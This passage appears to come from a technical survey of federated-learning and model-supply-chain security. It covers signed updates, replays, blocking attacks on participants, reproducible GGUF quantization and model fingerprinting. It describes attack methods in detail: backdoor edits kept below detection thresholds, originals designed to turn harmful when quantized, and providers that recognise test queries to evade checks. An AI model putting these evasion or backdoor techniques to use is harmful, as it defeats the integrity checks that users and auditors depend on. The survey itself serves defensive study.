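They attribute most of the 4.79 seconds to converting the model to bytes and hashing it, since checking an ML-DSA-87 signature on a short message took less than a thousandth of a second. But the participant converts and hashes the same model before signing, and that took only 0.09 seconds. The explanation therefore seems incomplete, and the server's software could probably be much faster.

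Participants sign in parallel, so Castiglione and colleagues expect the overhead per participant to scale well. However, one server has to check all the signatures. Each check takes 4.79 seconds, so checking 50 in sequence would take about four minutes per round, and the server would need to check several at once.

ECDSA, a widely used signature method, signed a short message about 58 times faster than ML-DSA-87 in the same tests, and its signatures were only 71 bytes. If quantum computers aren't a concern, ordinary signatures like these give a project the same protection against tampering with less computation and data.

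### Public keys that travel with the update

In PQ-FLCom's published algorithm, each participant sends its public key along with the update and signature, and the server uses that key to check the signature. If the server doesn't also check whose key it is, an interceptor can alter the update, sign it with their own private key and attach their own public key, and the signature will still be valid.

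The server therefore has to compare the key with the one it registered earlier for that participant. Castiglione and colleagues assume that the keys were distributed authentically at the start and leave the security of enrolment out of scope, but their algorithm doesn't include this comparison. Once the server has stored the right key, the participant doesn't need to send it again.

A federated learning server can authenticate participants' keys through either a certificate authority or "trust on first use", in which the server accepts the first key it receives from a participant and requires the same key afterwards. Trust on first use stops an interceptor who arrives later. But an interceptor present at first contact can register their own key, and the server would then reject the real participant's updates as forgeries.

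### The global model on its way back

The algorithm also shows no signature or encryption on the global model that the server sends out, even at level 2. It may just omit the step, because the cost formula and the timings include a server signature, and Castiglione and colleagues write that the server returns a signed model. A developer who followed the algorithm exactly would protect the updates but let an interceptor alter the global model on its way to participants, which can corrupt their training or expose their data.

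Sending the global model unencrypted also weakens level 2. An eavesdropper who compares the models from two successive rounds can calculate the average of the updates in between. With many participants this reveals little about any one of them, but in a round with only one valid update, the average is that participant's update.

### Preventing replays

At levels 1 and 2, the signature covers only the weights. An interceptor at a proxy could record a hospital's signed update in round 3 and send it again in place of the hospital's round 25 update. The signature would still be valid because the hospital did sign those weights.

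Suppose a weight was 0.20 in round 3 and has since risen to 0.50 in all five participants' updates. If an attacker replays one participant's round 3 update, the average falls to 0.44. Replaying the round 3 updates from all five would return the model to where it was 22 rounds earlier. The encryption at level 2 doesn't prevent this.

Castiglione and colleagues didn't test replays, but they suggest adding details such as the round number and the participant's identity to the signed data. A fuller version would be

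signature = Sign(private key, H(project, round, participant, hash of the global model, number of examples, update))

where H is again a hash function. Each item prevents a different kind of misuse:

| Item in the signed data | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Project | Reusing an update from another project in which the participant has the same key |
| Round number | Reusing an update from an earlier round |
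| Participant's identity | Submitting one participant's update under another's name |
| Hash of the global model | Averaging an update that started from an altered global model |
| Number of examples | Giving an update more weight in the average |

The server has to check each item against what it expects. It should also accept only one update per participant in each round, because an interceptor could otherwise resend a valid update.

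Flower's authentication uses a timestamp, which is less precise than a round number for detecting replays. The client's and server's clocks have to agree, and the server has to allow for some delay, during which a replay can succeed. The timestamp also isn't tied to the update, so a proxy that decrypts the traffic could attach a current signed timestamp to an old update.

The server should also sign the round number with the global model. A participant can then reject any model older than the last one it received. But if a phone was last online in round 12 and the project is now in round 20, an interceptor could still give it the signed model from round 13. The phone can prevent this by sending a random number with its request and requiring the server to include that number in the signature, as FLARE does at login. The server then has to make a separate signature for each participant instead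 of one per round.

### Genuine participants who send harmful updates

A hospital employee who wants to sabotage the model can train it on false data and sign the result with the hospital's real key. The update passes every check because the key is registered, the round number is correct and nobody has altered the update on the way. An attacker who has broken into the hospital's training machine can do the same. Castiglione and colleagues exclude such participants from their threat model and recommend combining signatures with other defences, such as robust averaging.

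*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues) uses hardware to check how a participant produced its update. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't interfere with. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program is running there. A server could require an attestation before it accepts a participant.

Earlier systems usually request such a statement only once, when the program starts. Guo and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because it proves only that training began in a known state. A participant might later skip the agreed data cleaning in one round, for example.

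They also object that these systems depend on keeping secrets inside the protected area. Researchers have repeatedly extracted such secrets through side channels, indirect clues such as the timing of memory access. An attacker who obtains a TLS key this way could send false updates over a connection the server trusts.

VerifiableFL runs each training step in what Guo and colleagues call an exclave, a protected area that prevents interference but holds no secrets. For every step, separate hardware signs a record containing hashes of the input data, the program that processed it and the result. The signing key stays in that hardware, where no software can read it.

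The records link together because the result of one step is the input to the next. Using made-up hashes, one hospital's part of a round might look like this:

| Step | Input | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the records | Patient records `d7` | Cleaning program `c1` | Cleaned records `e4` |
| Train | Cleaned records `e4`, global model `a1` | Training program `c2` | Update `u9` |
| Average | Update `u9` and the other updates | Averaging program `c3` | New global model `a2` |

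If the employee replaces the update with a harmful one whose hash is `u5`, the averaging record lists `u5` as an input, but no training record lists it as a result. If the employee skips the cleaning, the training record lists `d7` instead of `e4`. An outside auditor can follow these links from the final model back to the original data and find the break. The auditor could detect an interceptor's change to an update in the same way.

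Guo and colleagues built VerifiableFL on top of FLARE and tested it on Microsoft's Azure cloud. VerifiableFL added less than 10% to the training time of three models, including the language models BERT and GPT-2. Repeating the training to check a participant's work would take far longer, and might not produce exactly the same model because training involves randomness.

The records prove which program ran on which data, but not that the data is true. If the employee changes the diagnoses in the patient data before the first step, the hardware hashes the false data and every link is still intact. An auditor who has the hash of an agreed data set can detect a later substitution, but not data that was false from the start. The auditor may also check only after the server has averaged a harmful update into the model. And every participant needs suitable hardware, which is easier to require of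 ten hospitals than of thousands of phones.

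## Dropping traffic that cannot be read or altered

A router can drop an update even when it is encrypted and signed, and the receiver then has nothing to check. An attacker near a Wi-Fi network can also jam it with radio noise, or delay updates until they miss the server's deadline.

A missing update looks like an ordinary network failure. In Google's system, Bonawitz and colleagues found that on average 6 to 10% of phones dropped out because of computing errors, network failures or a change in the phone's state, such as its owner unplugging it. The server therefore usually selects 130 phones for every 100 updates it needs, so an attacker who blocks five of them doesn't delay the round.

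The spare phones make up the number of missing updates but do not replace what those updates contained. If the five blocked phones belong to the only people in the round who write in a minority language, the model learns nothing about that language from the round.

### Choosing whom to block

Severi and colleagues measured how much damage an attacker can do this way. They call their work the first study of network-level attackers in federated learning, although Shi and Sagduyu (2022), in *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, had already studied radio jamming earlier that year. Severi's attacker wants the model to fail on one class of input, such as articles on one subject, and to work normally on everything else. The study gives the attacker three levels of knowledge:

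| Setting | What the attacker sees on the network |
|---|---|
| Unencrypted | Who takes part in each round, and every update |
| Encrypted | Who takes part in each round |
| Encrypted and partly visible | Which of a fixed group of participants take part |

The unencrypted setting is a worst case that Severi and colleagues don't expect in practice. The encrypted setting is realistic because an eavesdropper can still see who takes part. In *FLARE* (2025, unrelated to NVIDIA's framework of the same name), an eavesdropper at a Wi-Fi access point identifies each device by its hardware address and records the size, direction and timing of its packets.

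In all three settings, the attacker also joins the project as an ordinary participant, receives the global model after every round, and has some examples of the target class. The attacker tests each new model on these examples and calculates

improvement = loss before the round − loss after the round

On unencrypted traffic, the attacker can do this for each participant's update separately. On encrypted traffic, the attacker can only test the new global model, and credits the improvement to everyone who took part. Averaging over many rounds then separates the participants. Suppose only A has examples of the target class:

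| Round | Participants | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0.15 |
| 2 | B and C | −0.05 |
| 3 | A and C | 0.13 |

A's average is 0.14, B's is 0.05 and C's is 0.04, so the attacker blocks A.

Identifying the participants who have the target class takes longer when there are many of them. In the main text experiment, 15 of 60 participants had the class and the server chose ten per round. Severi and colleagues estimate that only 5.6% of such rounds include none of the 15, so participants without the class are nearly always chosen in the same round as someone who has it, and share the credit. After 20 rounds, the attacker had correctly identified all 15 on unencrypted traffic but only nine on encrypted traffic. After 70 rounds on encrypted traffic, it had still correctly identified fewer than 12.

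The method also needs participants who return often. Google trained a keyboard model on data from 1.5 million users in 3,000 rounds, or 500 users per round if nobody took part twice. Since a round typically uses a few hundred phones, most users probably took part only once or twice, too few times for an attacker to score them. Google's server also sends the current model only to the phones it has selected, so an attacker would need many phones to see every version. The attack therefore suits training among a group of hospitals or banks better than training across millions of phones, unless the attacker scores whole regions or internet providers instead of individual phones.

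### How much accuracy the target class lost

The best-known result comes from an experiment on DBPedia, a collection of articles in 14 categories. Each of the 60 participants had 1,000 articles, and the attacker blocked five of the 15 who had articles in the target category. In a combined attack, the attacker also controlled five participants, who trained on mislabelled articles and multiplied their updates by ten. The table shows accuracy on the target category after 300 rounds, averaged over four runs. The defence, explained in the next part, makes the server choose useful participants more often.

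| | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Five participants blocked | 17% | 22% | 32% |
| Blocked, with the defence | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Blocked and poisoned | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocked and poisoned, with the defence and clipping | 94% | 95% | 93% |

The fall from 87% to 17% occurred without encryption, but encryption hardly helped. The attacker has the same information in the last two columns, so the gap between 22% and 32% suggests how much results vary by chance.

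The size of the fall is surprising, because ten participants with examples of the class could still reach the server. Severi and colleagues suggest that on harder tasks, the model forgets a class in rounds when nobody contributes examples of it. By their estimation method, blocking five of the 15 participants raises the share of such rounds from 5.6% to about 16%.

Someone who checked only overall accuracy would have seen it fall from 96% to 91%, because a 70-point loss in one of 14 equal-sized categories lowers the overall figure by just five points.

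Other tasks were less vulnerable. In a separate set of tests with a different target class and fewer rounds, the attacker again blocked five of 15 participants:

| Task | No attack | Five at random | Five chosen, unencrypted | Five chosen, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 53% | 54% | 1% | 6% |
| Pictures of clothing | 55% | 53% | 23% | 38% |
| Handwritten digits | 80% | 82% | 74% | 78% |

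Blocking participants at random did almost nothing, so the damage depends on blocking those who have data from the target class. When traffic was encrypted, the attack on digits barely worked, partly because the attacker identified fewer of these participants. In a test on clothing, an attacker who could see 20 of the 60 participants still reduced accuracy on the target class by about 44% of its original value, though the test assumed the attacker was fairly likely to see participants who had that class.

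The 0% in the combined attack is due in large part to the poisoning, which needs compromised participants as well as control of the network. On handwritten digits, poisoning alone did more damage than blocking alone when the server didn't limit the size of updates. With limits, blocking seven participants cut accuracy from 80% to 59%, poisoning through seven cut it to 66%, and doing both cut it to 40%.

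### Choosing useful participants more often

The defence uses the attacker's own method. The server scores participants by how much they improve the target class, and then doubles the chance of choosing those with the highest scores. If it favours k of n participants, the chances for each pick are

favoured participant: 2/n

any other participant: (n − 2k) / (n(n − k))

With 60 participants and 15 favoured, a favoured participant's chance rises from 1/60 to 1/30, and everyone else's falls from 1/60 to 1/90. The 15 supply half of all updates instead of a quarter.

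This explains how accuracy could end up higher than before the attack. In the text task, an average round originally included 2.5 participants with the target category. Blocking five of the 15 reduced this to about 1.7, and doubling the chances of the other ten would raise it to about 3.3. Severi and colleagues note that the method can also help when a category is rare and there is no attack.

Against the combined attack, the server needed both to choose useful participants more often and to use clipping. Accuracy was only 3% without clipping and 0% with clipping alone. A malicious participant could also exploit the scoring by sending good updates until the server favours it, then harmful ones.

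The server needs examples of the class under attack, but organisers often choose federated learning because they lack such data. Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, studied another way of scoring participants that needs test data on the server, which they consider infeasible for most real applications. The server must also suspect the right class. If it tried to protect all 14 categories at once, it might favour nearly every participant, which would have much the same effect as favouring none.

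Favouring some participants reduces the influence of the rest. Overall accuracy didn't suffer in the text task, where it reached 97%. But if the server doesn't favour the only hospital with records of a rare disease, that hospital's data counts for a third less, as in the example above.

The defence also depends on some useful participants still reaching the server. On handwritten digits, blocking six of the nine participants with one class cut accuracy from 92% to 25%, and the defence restored it only to 76%. In the text task, blocking all 15 cut accuracy to 0%, and the server cannot recover the missing data by choosing different participants. The server could even reduce accuracy further by repeatedly choosing blocked participants for their good scores in earlier rounds, so it should stop favouring participants that stop responding.

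### Blocking the global model

An attacker can also stop the global model from reaching a participant. Shi and Sagduyu tested blocking in both directions with ten simulated radio sensors that learned to tell two types of signal apart. Without an attack, the global model was 94.4% accurate after 100 rounds. In the worst cases, blocking one sensor's uploads reduced accuracy to 84.8%, and blocking one sensor's downloads reduced it to 63.1%.

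Blocking downloads did more harm than blocking uploads because the affected sensor kept training its own outdated model and sending it to the server, which averaged it with the others. Blocking uploads did the most harm when the sensor had the least accurate local model, probably because its data was unlike any other sensor's. Blocking downloads did the most harm to accuracy when the sensor had the most accurate local model, but blocking another sensor's downloads left accuracy at 96.2%, slightly higher than without an attack.

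*Keep It Simple* (2023) also found that random upload failures barely affected accuracy and that download failures reduced it more. A server can make a blocked download no more harmful than a blocked upload by rejecting updates that didn't start from the current global model. It can check this if participants sign their update together with a hash of the model they started from.

### Peer-to-peer learning

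In peer-to-peer federated learning, participants exchange models with their neighbours and average what they receive. An attacker can't stop everyone by blocking a single server, and if one link fails, an update may still arrive through other neighbours. In *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek (2023) simulated 20 sensors and an attacker whose two limited-range jammers could block up to 20 one-way links.

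| Links blocked | Average accuracy | Least accurate sensor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| Chosen at random | 93.0% | 87.5% |
| Chosen to split the network | 76.8% | 51.1% |
| All | 72.0% | 50.0% |

In the effective attack, the attacker looks for the smallest set of links that would split the network into separate parts if blocked. After the split, each part learns only from its own data. If the network stays connected, learning is slower but models still spread. An attacker who could block any ten two-way links did less damage, with an average of 89.7%.

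In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025) found a more gradual decline among 100 simulated vehicles that learned to recognise malicious messages. Average accuracy was 80.0% at first, 79.8% after an attacker jammed the ten best-performing vehicles, 74.1% after 50 and 68.1% after all of them. The vehicles also achieved 68.1% when each learned alone, so jamming removed only the benefit of cooperation.

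Missing updates can also help someone planting a backdoor, because fewer clean models dilute the harmful one. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, saw this effect while the models were 80 to 90% accurate. At 95% and above, the backdoor already worked so well that missing updates made no difference.

A participant who never returns is a harder problem. *Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning* (Stępka, Gisolfi and colleagues, 2025) reports small experiments in which one of three participants left after the fifth round. On a wine data set, accuracy barely changed when the participants had similar data, but fell from 97% to 55% when each had different classes. Reconstructing substitute data from the lost participant's last model and training on it raised accuracy to 82%. Attacks that recover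 training data use the same kind of technique, so a hospital might not want its partners to apply this remedy.

### Receipts, retries, other routes and alarms

Organisers can take several simpler measures, and most of them don't require the server to have any data.

| Measure | What it achieves | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt for each update | The participant knows whether the update arrived | It doesn't deliver the update |
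| Retries | Overcomes short interruptions | The attacker keeps blocking until the deadline |
| A second route, such as a mobile connection | Avoids an attacker on the first route | The attacker controls both, or a point where they meet |
| Alarm on uneven participation | Shows who has gone missing | Participants are often absent for ordinary reasons |
| More participants with similar data | Preserves the information if one is blocked | Nobody else has similar data |

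A receipt should include the round number and the update's hash, so an attacker can't reuse an old one. The attacker can block the receipt too, but a participant who receives none knows something is wrong and can try another route or phone the organisers.

Alarms work best in small projects. If a hospital's updates normally fail 8% of the time and the failures are independent, five in a row will fail by chance in about one of every 300,000 sequences of five. But a faulty firewall would cause the same pattern, so the alarm is a good reason to call the hospital but doesn't prove an attack. An attacker can also block only every second update, which is less effective but harder to notice.

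Long absences are normal for phones. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (2026) includes simulated participants who are available only half the time. To detect dropped traffic despite these absences, the server can compare completion rates between countries or internet providers. Google's logs show whether a phone failed when training began or trained successfully but failed to upload, and automatic monitors raise an alert when figures change substantially. A cluster of failed uploads on one network would deserve investigation. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* also recommends tracking dropouts over time to see whether particular participants disappear at crucial stages.

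An alarm based only on accuracy may miss a blocked participant, because that participant's test data is often missing too. Stricker and colleagues found that when participants had very different data, leaving the absent one out of the evaluation made the model look better than it was. They also found that a participant who rejoined for the last two rounds improved the final model more than one who took part only in the first two. Organisers who restore a blocked connection before training ends can therefore recover some of the lost performance.

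None of these measures stops a dishonest server operator from discarding updates after they arrive. Some systems decrypt and average updates inside a protected area of the processor that the operator can't read, but the operator still controls what goes in. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this control can reveal private updates as well as distort the model. For example, if the updates are 2, 4 and 9, their average is 5. If the operator restores the program's earlier state and repeats the calculation without the last update, the average is 3. The operator can then work out the missing update, since 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9.

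One remedy uses several servers that compare which updates they have received. With three servers, one of which may be dishonest, the servers start averaging only after two have confirmed their lists, so at least one of those lists comes from an honest server. This exposes a server that discards updates, but the design assumes that honest participants' messages reach the servers within a limited time, so it can't help a participant whose connection the attacker has cut.

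### A model file or security update that never arrives

Blocking is simpler when a team sends one finished model. If the recipient expects it, they will ask where it is, and the sender can use another route. They are less likely to notice a missing security update, because they may not know one exists. Blocking both the download and the announcement of a corrected model has the same effect as a rollback, because the recipient keeps running the flawed version, whose signature is still valid.

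The publisher can help recipients notice blocked traffic by signing a short statement every day that names the newest version and expires after, say, three days. If the recipient's software has no current statement, it can warn its operator. The attacker can't forge a new statement, and an old one soon expires, which limits how long the attacker can hide an update. Someone still has to respond to the warning and fetch the update another way.

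## Checking models that are converted or compressed after signing

Even a recipient who gets every signed release on time may run a different file from the one that was signed. People who run language models on their own computers mostly use quantized copies, which store each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, shrinking a model with seven billion weights from 14 GB to roughly 4 GB. Quantizing changes the file's bytes, so the original signature can't verify the copy, even if nobody tampered with it.

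Changing only the file format is easier to check than quantization or fine-tuning. Converting a PyTorch file to safetensors normally leaves every weight the same, so someone with both files can compare the weights one by one. Quantization rounds nearly all the weights, and fine-tuning may change all of them on purpose. As Spoczynski and Melara point out, each such step requires a new hash and a new signature.

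### What the converter's own signature proves

The person who makes the quantized copy usually doesn't work for the original publisher. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) considers whether this person could simply sign the copy. Suppose a laboratory signs its model, and a volunteer quantizes it, adds a backdoor and signs the result. Both signatures are valid, but the volunteer's signature proves only who published the copy, not that it was faithfully made from the laboratory's model.

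To check that a converted or compressed model came from the signed original, someone has to repeat the conversion on that original and compare the result with the published copy. Software developers do this with ordinary programs and call it a reproducible build. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, are byte-for-byte identical when rebuilt.

A recipient can also check the signature on the original model and then quantize the model themselves. This removes the third party, but the recipient has to download the full-size model.

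### The 198 repositories

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For each, they checked whether an outsider could find everything needed to rebuild a typical file bit for bit: the full-precision weights, any calibration data, the version of the conversion software and the settings used to build that software.

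None of the 198 repositories passed. GGUF has no standard field for the build settings, so the file's metadata alone could not have been enough to pass. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model description pages. Nineteen pages listed the release of llama.cpp, the program that usually does the conversion, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the relevant arithmetic setting.

The source material was easier to find. For 148 repositories, the weights and any calibration data were available, and only the software record was missing. This count is lenient because, for some fine-tuned models, the parent model's weights were enough to qualify.

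The zero measures what publishers disclose. It doesn't mean that nobody could rebuild these files, and Liu and Tsai went on to rebuild several.

### How floating-point arithmetic changes the file

A 4-bit GGUF format divides the weights into small blocks. Each block has a scale, and each weight has a whole-number code from 0 to 15. In simplified form,

weight ≈ scale × code

The program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. A slightly different scale can change the codes as well. For example, a weight of 0.56 is stored as code 6 with a scale of 0.100, which gives 0.600, but as code 5 with a scale of 0.105, which gives 0.525.

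The choice of scale depends on how the computer rounds. Many calculations in the search have the form a × b + c. A processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can do both in one operation and round once, which compilers call contraction. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. If the processor rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088. When two scales are almost equally good, this difference can change which one the program keeps.

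Liu and Tsai quantized the same 1.5-billion-weight model on an ARM-based Apple computer and an x86 Linux computer. With default settings, the two computers produced different files in three of four formats. Turning off contraction made the files match in all four.

Turning contraction off hardly affected the model's quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with it off and 10.744 with the default setting, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

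### Rebuilding eight published files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild two files from each of four repositories in their sample. All four repositories contained versions of Qwen and came from a publisher who discloses more than most.

| Information used | Exact matches on x86 | Exact matches on ARM |
|---|---|---|
| The model page and its linked files | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Also the full recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
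| Also the full recipe, with contraction off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The recipe is the number format of each tensor. A name such as "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard recipe, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision in three of the models, so Liu and Tsai read the actual formats from the published files. The contraction setting made no difference on x86 because contraction was already off in the default build there.

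The one failure on x86 was a file from an older llama.cpp release, which adapts its calculations to the processor of the machine that builds it. Six builds failed to reproduce the file, and the closest matched 170 of its 339 tensors. On ARM, two more files failed, each because of a single tensor in which blocks of zeros had different codes but the same values.

The trial shows that recent files can be rebuilt exactly, but it is too small to show how often this would work. IBM's Granite, a model from another developer, also matched once Liu and Tsai supplied the recipe.

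They compared only the weights, because the conversion program writes local file paths into the metadata. The tokenizer and chat template came from the published file, so a harmful template like Mir2k's would have passed this test. Someone checking a converted model has to separately compare those parts with the original.

### Calibration data

Some conversions use an importance matrix, a file that shows which weights matter most for typical text. The person converting the model creates it by running the original model on a collection of text, and the conversion program then prioritizes preserving those weights.

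Liu and Tsai tried to recreate a published matrix from the same model and text. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. When they quantized the model with their version, 141 of 335 tensors changed. The converter therefore has to publish the matrix itself and its hash, not just the text.

### Why a statistical comparison misses a targeted edit

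If exact rebuilding fails, a verifier could still check whether the differences look like ordinary rounding. Liu and Tsai measured each weight change against the standard deviation of its tensor's weights. The contraction setting changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Moving a randomly chosen code up or down by one typically changed the weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much.

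One check counts the weights that have moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. It exposes widespread random tampering, but the verifier has to allow for legitimate differences. If the verifier doesn't know how the converter built the software, that means allowing for several possible builds, and an attacker could then hide about two million random one-step changes in a model with 1.1 billion quantized weights.

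A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai edited the row of numbers that the model uses to score one word, and kept every change below 0.1 standard deviations. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of three prompts. None of the study's three statistical tests detected it, but an exact comparison with a rebuilt file would have.

Rebuilding a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If the attacker changes m of N blocks and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding a change is at least

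1 − e^(−km/N)

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, a verifier needs to check roughly 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one block is altered, the verifier would have to check almost the whole file for the same chance.

### What a conversion record should contain

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a record of the conversion's inputs. The record also needs the hash of the finished file, so that recipients know which download it describes.

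| Item | What to record | Why a verifier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Hash of the exact full-precision file | To start from the right weights |
| Recipe | Number format of every tensor | The format's name may not match what the converter did |
| Calibration data | Hash of the importance matrix, with the file available | Nobody may be able to recreate it exactly |
| Software | Release, compiler, processor type and contraction setting | The same recipe can produce different bytes |
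| Other parts | Hashes of the tokenizer, template and metadata | Comparing weights doesn't cover them |
| Result | Hash of the finished file | To link the record to the download |

The source file must also be traceable to the original publisher, because converters often make their own full-precision GGUF file first. Liu and Tsai recreated this file exactly from the developer's weights in the one case they tested.

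Independent volunteers could repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a public log, so most users wouldn't have to rebuild anything themselves. A mismatch reported by one honest volunteer would be enough to expose an altered file. The tool ggufpacker already records the necessary settings for the files it produces, but none of the signing and record-keeping standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires the calibration file or the full build settings.

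### Malicious originals

Exact rebuilding can't expose an original that an attacker designed to become harmful when quantized. If the quantization scale is 0.1, every weight between 0.35 and 0.45 rounds to 0.4. An attacker can first create a harmful quantized model, then adjust the full-precision weights within these ranges until the original behaves well. An honest converter turns that original back into the harmful version, and everyone who repeats the conversion gets the same file.

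Liu and Tsai cite *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 attack of this kind on GGUF. In a preliminary test, they ran its public code on one small model and did not get a working backdoor, but that is weak evidence about the attack in general. A recipient should test the quantized copy as well as the original, although ordinary tests can miss a backdoor in either.

An attacker could also choose a harmful importance matrix. The record would show which matrix the converter used, but not whether it was safe.

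### Fine-tuned copies

A fine-tuned model is supposed to behave differently from the original, so a difference alone isn't suspicious. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives the example of a team that asks its supplier to move its code to a new internal domain. The updated model replaces one web address with another, which an attacker might also want it to do.

The study fine-tuned a small language model 1,520 times to test whether another language model can detect backdoors from a summary of the weight changes. In 1,424 of these copies, training changed all the weights in the model's main layers, so a reviewer can't look for a few altered weights as they could after a direct edit.

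The other 96 copies used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small matrices. If the supplier sends these matrices as a separate file, the signature on the original model is still valid, and the recipient only needs to trust that file. The supplier should sign the file together with the hash of the original model.

A verifier can also repeat part of the training. In *PoTS* (2025), the trainer hands over the updated weights and a recipe that includes the batch size, random seeds and software. The verifier repeats a training step for selected layers, starting with the last one, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the ones the trainer supplied. Different hardware rounds differently, so the verifier has to accept a small distance. As with quantization, a careful attacker might hide an edit within that tolerance.

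### Test inputs that react to small changes

A customer whose model runs on a cloud provider's computers can't hash the file in use, and a dishonest provider could report the hash of the original while running something else. The customer can only send inputs and look at the answers.

Ordinary inputs often fail to reveal small changes to a model. Suppose a classifier calculates 0.5a + 0.5b and outputs "stop sign" if the result is above 1. An ordinary image with a = 2 and b = 2 scores 2. If someone reduces the first weight to 0.49, the score falls to 1.98 and the output stays the same. An input near the threshold, with a = 1.01 and b = 1, scores 1.005 before the change and about 0.995 after it, so the output changes.

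The idea dates from 2018, when He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, introduced what they called sensitive samples. They start with an ordinary image and adjust it slightly to increase

S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x) / ∂W‖²

Here f is the model's output for input x, and W is the set of weights to protect. S(x) is large if small changes to the weights have a large effect on the output. The owner records the original model's answers to a few images with large S(x) and later sends the same images to the provider.

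In their main experiment, He and colleagues put a backdoor into a face recognition model and compared only the names it returned. One image revealed the change in 94.1% of trials, two in 99.8% and three in all of them. In a test on traffic signs, two sensitive images detected almost every altered model, while two ordinary images detected 10.6%.

If a unit in the network outputs 0 for an image, that image can't reveal small changes to the weights that multiply this output. He and colleagues therefore chose images that activated as many units as possible, but ten images still left about a fifth of the tracked units inactive.

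### Language models and honest compression

Language models are harder to test because they choose words partly at random. For each test prompt, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, record the 50 tokens (words or parts of words) most likely to begin the original model's reply. The test raises an alarm if the provider's model begins its reply with any other token.

In tests of fine-tuning, backdoor training and compression on five language models, a single prompt detected between 43.4% and 100% of the changes, depending on the model and type of change. Five prompts together detected at least 99.2%. The tests raised no false alarms on intact models at normal settings, but 2.8% of five-prompt tests did when the provider allowed more randomness than the owner had recorded.

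*RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by asking the model the same question repeatedly and checking whether a different randomness setting could explain the answers. With five prompts, at most 0.54% of tests on intact models raised a false alarm.

In Bai's study, the test also flagged compressed models that had no backdoor and had only undergone ordinary 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. Sensitive inputs therefore can't show whether a quantized copy is faithful to its original. An owner who expects the provider to run a quantized version should create the inputs from that exact version. He et al. similarly warned in 2018 that their method can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate update.

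### Providers that recognise the test

He and colleagues argued that their images looked so natural that an attacker could hardly recognise them as tests. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, tested this claim for five methods, including a later version of the 2018 method. In their scenario, a dishonest provider keeps a copy of the original model, uses it to answer any query that looks like a test, and answers all other queries with the altered model.

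A provider that knew the owner's method recognised 96.1 to 100% of the test images and wrongly flagged at most 4.8% of ordinary ones on average. The table shows how this affects an owner who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least ten changed answers.

| Test images | Changed answers without filtering | Changed answers with filtering | Images needed with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSF, the 2018 approach | 13.0% | 0.01% | 151,400 |
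| IBSF | 45.8% | 0.02% | 96,400 |
| SDBF | 49.4% | None seen | At least 708,000 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.4% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 0.6% | 2,589 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 7.0% | 221 |

Hoque and colleagues also prove that the weakness is partly unavoidable. The provider can make its own altered version of the model and see which inputs the two versions answer differently. If the alteration changes answers for test images 42 percentage points more often than for ordinary images, this method alone lets the provider tell the two kinds apart correctly 71% of the time, when it sees equal numbers of both. The researchers designed test images that were harder to spot, but these revealed changes hardly more often than ordinary images did.

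Keeping the method secret helps in some cases. When the provider trained its filter on MiSentry but the owner used PublicCheck, the owner needed only 66 images. But when the owner used SSF, IBSF or SDBF, a filter trained only on the other four methods still recognised at least 98% of the images.

Ordinary images aren't a complete substitute. The figure of 221 is an average over six kinds of change, including fine-tuning and compression, and a small backdoor may change the model's output on almost no ordinary images. The study also covers only image classifiers. Test prompts for language models may be even easier to recognise, since the unrestricted ones in Bai's study were mostly gibberish. Making them read more naturally reduced the detection rate with five prompts to 93.4%.

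Users who have never had the original model can still monitor a service for changes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts where two or more tokens are tied as the most likely next token, and report costs 30 times lower than earlier methods. For services that also return token probabilities, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that these can reveal a single step of fine-tuning. Both methods compare a service with its own earlier outputs, so they can't show that the first version was genuine.

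### Fragile watermarks

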